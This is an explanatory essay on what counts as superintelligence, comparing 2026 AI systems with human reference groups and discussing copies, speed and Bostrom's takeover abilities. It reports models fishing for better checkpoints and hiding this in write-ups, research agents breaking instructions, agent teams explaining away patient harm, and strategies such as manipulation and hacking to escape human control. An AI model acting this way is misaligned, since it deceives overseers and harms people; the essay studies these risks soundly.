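They use "AGI" for an AI at roughly the level of the median person, which leaves a large gap between AGI and the collective standard. A system that performs at expert level across a broad range of tasks, but not above it, falls well inside that gap, and they accept that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence. If the reference group is trained professionals, an AI that meets the working definition would most naturally fall there too.

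### How many people are still better

The world has about 8.2 billion people, so even a very high percentile can leave a great many who are better than the AI.

| Share of humanity the AI beats | People who are still better |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.9999999% | About 8 |

Excluding children would cut these figures by somewhat less than a third. Their practical meaning depends on how many people have the skill at all.

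Most people cannot hack, so an AI with a beginner's knowledge of hacking would beat 99% of humanity. The professional association ISC2 put the world's active cybersecurity workforce at 5.5 million in *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024). That is about one person in 1,500. An AI that beat 99.9% of humanity could still be worse than all of these professionals, because the remaining 0.1% is 8.2 million people. To beat everyone outside the profession and half the people in it, the AI would have to outperform about 99.97% of humanity.

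Even the typical security professional may be the wrong comparison, because many of them monitor networks, carry out audits or train staff and never write an attack. Suppose that 5,000 people in the world can find unknown flaws in well-defended software and turn them into working attacks. An AI at the 99th percentile of the security workforce would still have 55,000 professionals ahead of it, who could include all 5,000 of these specialists. To beat half the specialists, it would need to outperform roughly 99.99997% of humanity.

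These specialists often have government backing. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) describes zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, as a strategic resource in the competition between the United States and China. An AI trying to break into a well-protected military network would face an organisation with money, staff and years of preparation, so the collective standard is closer to the right test.

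An attacker only has to beat the defenders protecting its target, not the best defenders in the world. There are many more dental practices than military networks, and a dental practice may have nobody who understands its network. An AI with the skills of an ordinary professional could be enough to break in.

Persuasion differs from hacking because nearly everyone practises it. Children talk their parents into buying things, and adults negotiate with colleagues and landlords. The skilled population is therefore close to the whole population, and an AI at the 99th percentile is better than people who have practised all their lives. That is much more impressive than reaching the same percentile in hacking.

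An AI more persuasive than 99% of people might still make little practical difference. Suppose the median person can win over ten listeners in 100 on some question, and a person at the 99th percentile can win over 15. An AI that matched the second person would win over only five more listeners in 100 than the median person, and the 82 million people ahead of it would include many of the world's best politicians, preachers and salespeople. If the person at the 99th percentile could win over 60, an AI with the same rank would be alarming. Only experiments that measure how many minds AI and human persuaders change can show which case is closer to the truth. A ranking of persuasive skill also leaves out trust, which often depends on who is speaking. A patient may take advice from a family doctor that they would ignore from a more eloquent stranger.

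For paid work, the relevant people are those an employer could hire. A firm that needs an accountant usually chooses among fairly ordinary accountants, so an AI that matched the median accountant at a lower price could replace a lot of accounting work. Matching the median corresponds to level 2 on the scale of Morris and colleagues. They associate job displacement with level 3, and say that OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work, fits level 4 better. These levels seem too high as thresholds for the start of displacement, though they may be about right for the point at which employers would rarely prefer a person for the quality of their work. An AI that competes with whole firms, for example by designing and selling its own airliner, has to outperform organisations.

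### Ten skills at once

Percentiles can also make an AI look weaker than it is. In any one skill, an AI at the 99th percentile is behind 82 million people. But if ten skills were completely unrelated, the chance that a person was in the top 1% at all of them would be 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. A population about 12 billion times the world's present one would contain one such person on average.

Real abilities are correlated, so all-rounders are more common than they would be if abilities were independent. In *The number of exceptional people* (2025), Gignac simulated 20 million people with three traits (intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability), using correlations based on published research. Conscientiousness and emotional stability had a correlation of 0.42, while intelligence was almost unrelated to either. Because of that one moderate correlation, about 85 people in a million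 were at least two standard deviations above average on all three traits, seven times the roughly 12 in a million expected if the traits were independent.

The effect is far larger with ten skills. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of skills has a correlation of 0.3, about 600 people in the world would be in the top 1% at all ten. If the correlation is 0.5, nearly 80,000 would be. These figures are rough because bell curves are least reliable at the extremes, but they show that the claim that no living person could match the system depends heavily on which ten skills are on the list.

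Such people may well exist for ten mental abilities of the kind that psychologists test, but almost certainly not for ten professions. Someone who needed eight years to become a very good surgeon, and another eight for each of nine other professions, would need 80 years of training. The amount of training also depends on the reference group. A person probably needs only a year or two of study to be in the top 1% of humanity at glassblowing, Latin or hacking, since so few people have tried them, but reaching the top 1% of those who practise any one of them takes a career.

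An AI that met the working definition would have a wider range of skills than any individual, even if specialists were better than it in every field. This could be an advantage in a fraud that requires programming, accounting and fluent Portuguese, where a person with only one of those skills would need two accomplices. But organisations get the same range by hiring. Ten specialists who are each better than the AI at their own skill can beat it at tasks that need those skills, provided they can work together quickly enough.

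### What follows from each standard

Even if the reference group is everybody, anyone with access to an AI that meets the working definition could use it to produce better work in almost any field than almost anyone chosen at random could. This includes untrained people with bad intentions, unless the developer prevents it. Weakly defended computer networks would be at greater risk, and ordinary people would often talk to an AI more persuasive than almost anyone they know, though perhaps not by much.

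That version of the definition does not imply that AI would replace workers on a large scale. To do that, the AI would have to match professionals at a competitive price. A definition that compares the AI with professionals implies that it can match them, but not that its price would be competitive.

Under either version, people could still catch the AI's mistakes. If 82 million people, or even 8,200, are better than an AI at some task, some of them can check its work and find errors in its plans. This safeguard disappears only under something like Yudkowsky's standard, where no human or group can predict how the AI will go wrong. In practice, the safeguard could weaken much sooner, because the 8,200 people might be busy, expensive or unaware that there was anything to check.

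An AI would have to beat whole organisations to defeat a national intelligence agency or outcompete the largest companies in their own industries. Meeting the collective standard would be strong evidence that it could, though not proof, since real organisations have better tools than were available in 2010. Overpowering humanity as a whole is harder. The cybersecurity workforce alone has 5.5 million people, 275 times as many as a group of 20,000 experts, and governments can direct some of them against a common threat.

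An AI that meets the working definition might also come to meet the collective standard without any individual copy becoming more capable. An operator with enough chips could run 20,000 expert-level copies, as many as there are people in the human group in the example above. Whether those copies could outperform the human group depends on how fast they run and how well they work together.

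## How near the AI systems of 2026 come to the definition

The two strongest public models in early December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that both top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, but that neither met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees on tasks from its daily work. AI is far ahead of the best human specialists at some tasks and clearly behind ordinary professionals at others. It does best on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

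### Software tasks and time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its researchers Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. The horizon indicates how hard the tasks are, and the AI is typically several times faster than a person on those it completes.

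METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It runs an AI agent on each task six times, and reviewers check for cheating.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and reads off the point where that chance is 50%.

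The curve has this form:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and k is 0.8, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 4.8 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks that take about five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short.

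Failures also cluster on particular tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it always completed a third, always failed a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated attempts would have helped only with the last group.

In November 2026 METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Twenty-seven hours is less than three and a half eight-hour days, though *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) calls it about a working week.

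An AI with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of all 27-hour tasks, so the horizon alone can't show whether it beats people. METR's direct comparison is more useful, and in it models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Those people are professionals with about five years' experience on average, so this is a much harder test than beating the typical adult. However, they started each task without knowing its background, as a new employee or a freelancer would, and engineers who already know the software would be faster.

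The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Long tasks are a particular problem because METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the suite it used in January 2026.

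A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can do may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get only a little harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, then get steadily harder. Going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks is therefore a much bigger achievement than going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks.

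Estimates from everyday research work are far lower than those from these tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, its ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with the 26.7 hours extrapolated from benchmarks.

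The 80% threshold accounts for part of that gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon on this work is therefore probably around two hours, still far short of 27 hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. Applying the working definition would also require knowing how often people succeed at the same requests, some of which may have been impossible.

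### Exams, puzzles and computer use

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines, written by specialists in their own fields. In early 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al.) reported that the best model scored 8% on the full set. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, which probably account for some of the rise. Because each question draws on a specialist's knowledge, almost certainly no individual could score anywhere near 74% unaided. A specialist might still beat the model within one field.

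In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results, among many others:

- **Mathematics:** 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a set of research-level problems.
- **Novel puzzles:** 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which the player has to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.
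- **Computer use:** 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, with credit for partly finished tasks. Astra took about 40 minutes per task.
- **Professional workflows:** 41.4% on AutomationBench, up from 18.1% for OpenAI's previous model.

ARC-AGI-3 provides the clearest comparison with people. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI ran the test with two settings changed to match real use, and says neither change was aimed at ARC-AGI-3. The result weakens the old objection that AI does well only on problems resembling its training data. OpenAI also rated Astra "Critical" in hacking, the first of its models to reach that level (*Safety overview*, 2026).

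The other three scores are percentages of the maximum score, and without human results on the same tasks they don't show how many people the model beats. A model that scores 41% could be better than most office workers or much worse.

### Open problems in mathematics and computer science

AI has gone furthest beyond human ability in mathematics. During 2026 it solved or helped to solve problems that had defeated specialists for decades:

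- **May:** An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).
- **July:** A counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown by this month that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), thought it highly unlikely that brute force could have found it.
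- **September:** OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which some 10,000 AI agents had found. As Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), the proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force.
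- **October:** OpenAI's AI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of another Millennium Prize problem.
- **October:** AI at OpenAI and at Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. Many results in computer science had assumed it, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's model found the core algorithm with no human input.
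- **November:** AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This contradicts some people's assumption that AI mainly finds counterexamples.

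On these particular problems, AI has outdone whole research fields as well as the best individuals, which is the kind of comparison the collective standard requires. People did contribute to these results, however. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, although OpenAI denies having seen that work. The outside experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof said OpenAI had not properly credited the human research that the proof builds on.

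Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof, so an agent can fail thousands of times and use up only computing power. Epoch AI studied whether AI progress has sped up and found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. Automatic checking makes it easy to train AI in both with reinforcement learning, and Epoch warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

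### Research without an answer key

Good's intelligence explosion depends on AI being better than people at designing AI. That work includes a lot of programming, which AI does well, but it also requires choosing a promising question, noticing that an approach has failed, and deciding what would count as an answer.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of this ability. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and told them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. It then compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. In the researchers' method, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

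Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training. That gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Newer models, whose training data had probably included the human paper, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

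In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research question from each of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further computing for experiments and access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

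The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the $3,000. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also broke explicit instructions, including limits on length.

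Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. The models in both studies are older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and a few months make a big difference when horizons double every 3.6 months.

In METR's more recent tests, from November, models also did worse when the task needed judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

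Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

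METR, by contrast, concluded that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the difference, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

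Even a doubling of research output would not show that AI is the better researcher, since a good assistant can double the output of a laboratory that would achieve little without its director. METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. It found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

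### Learning on the job, and physical work

A new employee who starts slowly may become indispensable within months by learning on the job. AI models are much weaker at this kind of learning. METR warns that its tasks leave out the earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a project that most real jobs depend on. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

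Developers have found partial substitutes. In OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when a job grows too long for the model to take in at once, and can search the earlier material. It also scored 96.3% on a test of finding details in texts of up to a million tokens (word fragments), compared with 73.8% for its predecessor. These abilities should help with long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero in the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues. But notes record facts much better than skill, so a trainee surgeon who wrote down everything a teacher said could still operate badly.

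AI systems are much further from the definition if the tasks include physical work. All the results above come from software, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* pointed out that people still do household tasks better than robots. A language model that can prove a famous conjecture would need a robot to clear a table, and the robot would probably do it worse than a person.

### Arguments over the label

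Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that Astra could be considered AGI. His colleague Sam Altman went further in July, saying we are "in the singularity", a term for runaway technological change. Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) rejects that description.

Google DeepMind's leaders expect AGI soon. In November Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, provisionally estimating it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), but he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Almost no human could pass that test, so Hassabis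 and Legg may be forecasting quite different systems.

Others think the talk of superintelligence is hype. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'superintelligence' near?"), argue that the summer's hacking incidents mainly exposed poor security and that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. The autumn's results make the claim about mathematics hard to maintain. Their wider warning against taking companies' descriptions at face value has held up better, given the misleading write-ups in Epoch's test.

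Brockman's view is defensible if he means human-level AGI and the task list is mostly short, self-contained work. The same models probably come close to the working definition if they are compared with everybody and physical tasks don't count. They clearly fall short if they are compared with trained professionals on a list that gives proper weight to open-ended projects and jobs that take months to learn.

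The table applies these comparisons to each family of tasks. Some entries are estimates, because few tests include people from every reference group.

| Task family | Highest group AI has passed | Who is still ahead, or not yet compared |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained programming and optimisation | Skilled professionals, in most tests | Engineers who know the project well |
| Proving or refuting stated conjectures | Whole research fields, on some famous problems | Nobody has solved P versus NP or the Yang–Mills "mass gap" |
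| Academic questions across many disciplines | Probably every individual, on breadth | Specialists within their own fields |
| Unfamiliar interactive puzzles | The human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 | The best human players |
| Using ordinary computer software | Unclear | No human results to set beside Astra's scores |
| Open-ended AI research | Typical adults | Researchers who publish at leading conferences |
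| Designing evaluations and grading arguments | Unclear | The people in METR's comparisons |
| Learning a job over months | None shown | Probably ordinary employees |
| Household and other physical work | None, across the whole family | Typical adults |

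## How speed, copies and coordination turn better performance into power

An AI that is only slightly better than a person at each task could still beat a large group of people if it worked much faster than they did, or if thousands of copies of it worked well together. Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom imagined a simulated human brain running 10,000 times faster than the original, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
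- **Collective superintelligence** is a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing person or organisation across many general fields.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. Giving a chimpanzee more time, or more chimpanzees to work with, would not get it to calculus.

Bostrom argued that any one of the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually build the other two. An AI of ordinary professional ability might be enough for speed or collective superintelligence, while quality superintelligence requires an AI that thinks better than people do.

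### What digital minds can do that brains cannot

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve:

1. **Input and output speed.** A language model can take in several books in seconds.
2. **Processing speed.** More computing power can speed up one chain of reasoning or run many chains side by side.
3. **Memory.** A model can keep far more in view at once than a person can, and today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
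4. **Independence from hardware.** The same program can move to a faster or cheaper computer, perhaps even while it is running.
5. **Lossless copying.** An operator can copy a system's memories along with its code, so a new copy starts with everything the original knew. The operator can also pause copies, back them up and restore them.
6. **Shared experience.** Copies can exchange complete records of what they did. Identical copies can even share the raw adjustments that learning makes to their weights.

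Copying and sharing are powerful together. A developer could train one specialist AI on many lifetimes of simulated or recorded experience, run as many copies as the work required, and stop the spare ones when demand fell. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that a society of superintelligent AIs would develop its culture much faster than people do, because speech and writing limit how quickly people can share what they know.

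The sixth advantage is the least developed in practice, because the models of 2026 learn little on the job and so have little to share. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that copies of one model should collaborate better than people, because any adjustment to the weights works for all of them. A reader objected that tuning a model for one task slightly damages its performance on others, so a developer probably could not merge a million separately tuned specialists into one model with all their skills. Copies can still exchange notes and code as human colleagues do, but faster.

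Brains may keep some advantages. Genewein and colleagues accept that analogue computation could in principle use less energy. They also discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. Machines may not need such models and so may never develop them.

### Counting the labour

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 copies of an AI around the clock, and each works ten times as fast as a person. Each copy runs 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so it does the work of 42 people. Together, the copies do the work of 4.2 million people.

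Tenfold speed is a reasonable assumption. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second, or roughly 1,600 words a minute, while a good typist might manage 80. But much of a model's output is intermediate reasoning, so its speed advantage in finished work is smaller.

The chips for such a workforce already exist. Epoch AI estimated that the world's Blackwell chips, a recent Nvidia generation, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 when running a strong open-weight model. The low figure is for long jobs typical of agents, and would support up to about 14 million agents at once at 35 tokens a second each.

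*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates from projected memory chip shipments for 2025 to 2027 that the resulting hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. This comparison ignores any advantage in speed. Even at the low end of the estimate, 100,000 copies would use about 0.3% of the capacity.

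Such numbers quickly go out of date. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than its raw computing power, which grew 2.6 times over the same year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that continues, a budget that pays for 100,000 copies today will pay for at least 6.4 million in three years.

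### What more copies cannot speed up

Four million workers are useful only if there are four million things for them to do at the same time. When some steps of a job have to wait for earlier ones, a rule known as Amdahl's law gives the most that extra workers can achieve:

$$S = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

Here S is how many times faster the job goes than with one worker, s is the share of the work that must happen in sequence, and n is the number of workers. S cannot exceed 1/s, however large n becomes.

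| Share of the job done in sequence | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | 100,000 copies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 times faster | 9.99 | 9.999 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 909 | 990 | 1,000 |

If 10% of a job must be done in sequence, going from 100 copies to 100,000 makes it only 9% faster. The operator would get more done by splitting the copies among 1,000 separate jobs. The figure of 4.2 million workers is therefore fairly realistic for work made up of many independent pieces, such as answering customers, but badly misleading for a single large project.

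Running AI copies faster shortens work that must be done in sequence, which adding more copies cannot do. If a project would take one person ten years, including one year of steps that must be done in order, a team of 20,000 people would still need just over a year. A team of 100 AI copies with the same ability as the people, but ten times their speed, would finish in under six weeks. A small group of fast, merely competent copies can thus beat an organisation 200 times its size, as long as the sequential work is thinking. If it is a year of following patients in a drug trial, both teams need at least a year.

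Research involves a lot of such waiting. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that standard economic models ignore this waiting, since they assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more engineers work at once, but somebody has to invent those tools first. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion. But if the tools for dividing up work improve too slowly, automated research might speed up progress without the runaway acceleration that Good predicted.

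Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If a model always overlooks the same step in a problem, a million copies will overlook it too, whereas 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance of success each would have a 63% chance of solving it. Trammell expects developers to eventually make teams of AIs more varied than human teams, but he calls their current lack of variety a severe limitation.

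Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mainly add speed and do much less to make harder problems solvable. By his figures, token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose by only 60%. Experiments also need scarce chips, which may explain part of the gap.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is hard to reconcile with the gloomier versions of this view. According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work even if the agents were no faster than people. We can't tell from this result alone how much the number of agents mattered, because 100 agents might have found the proof in a few weeks, or never. Automatic checking also helps a large team, since 9,999 agents can fail harmlessly if one succeeds, which wouldn't be true of a surgical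 team.

### How teams of agents fail

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers, on the same job. They had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No software could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

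The teams' software was usually less safe. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With two weaker models, the gap was about five points or less. But more capable models did not always have wider gaps. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

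Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Each programmer kept to its own part of the software, and teams tested the finished product on real data less often. When agents did notice harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or pass it on. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Diffusion of responsibility was a weaker explanation for the recommender.

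Adding reviewers or a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work. That brought most teams close to the level of single agents.

This experiment involved only Claude models and measured how teams traded safety against cost, so it does not show that teams get less done. Earlier work by Shen and colleagues, on which Srinivasan and colleagues build, found organisations of AI agents more effective than individual agents, though less aligned. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) warns against assuming that groups of agents will be intelligent just because groups of people can be, since groups of people can also be stupid. That is fair, but a failure that a job title and a document can largely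 fix looks more like bad management than a permanent limit. Developers may also get better results by training models for teamwork instead of just prompting them, as Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted they would.

### Bostrom's six strategic abilities

More labour gives an AI power only if the labour goes into something that affects other people. Bostrom picked out six abilities that would be particularly important to an AI trying to take control of the world, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises:

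| Ability | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Gaining support, steering people's actions and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
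| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

An AI that lacked some of these abilities could use others to gain them. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research might develop the social skills it was missing. Bostrom's takeover scenario begins with an AI improving itself.

Bostrom calls one of these abilities a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. This is far stricter than the working definition, which an AI could meet without having any superpowers. To have a hacking superpower, an AI would have to outdo the 5.5 million people in the cybersecurity workforce, every intelligence agency and every other AI combined.

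Copies could close part of that gap. If each copy put in as many hours as 42 workers, about 131,000 copies would match the hours of the entire cybersecurity workforce. But rivals can run copies too. If their models were of similar quality, an AI running on 1% of the world's chips would face opponents with the other 99%. An AI is much more likely to acquire a superpower if it is well ahead of all other AIs than if it is well ahead only of people.

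### From intelligence to power

The best-known argument that intelligence brings power compares people with other animals. Scott Alexander, in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), points out that lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, yet people keep them in zoos and hold them on the brink of extinction. He attributes this control entirely to intelligence and argues that a superintelligence might have the same kind of advantage over people.

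Alexander raises the objection that a lone superintelligence might do no better than a lone human among lions, who would be killed if there were nothing to make tools from. He answers that the superintelligence would start inside human civilisation, with people to persuade and computers to use. He cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who turned a design posted to an internet forum into a multibillion-dollar fortune. This is one success among many failed schemes, but it shows that somebody can become very rich without appearing in person. Alexander's answer also weakens his argument. If the AI's power comes from people and their machines, people could limit it by refusing to cooperate or by cutting off access, which lions cannot do to us.

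The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the comparison between species in a review of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humanity its enormous power. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans had no such effect. Bostrom expected the relation of a superintelligence to a person to be like that of a person to a mouse. Davis asked, "What if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not control how mice live.

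Davis's examples show that power does not rise steadily with intelligence. They fit a threshold at least as well. Brains grew for hundreds of millions of years with little effect on which species dominated the planet, and then a modest further change had an enormous effect. Neither Davis nor Alexander can show whether there is another threshold above human intelligence.

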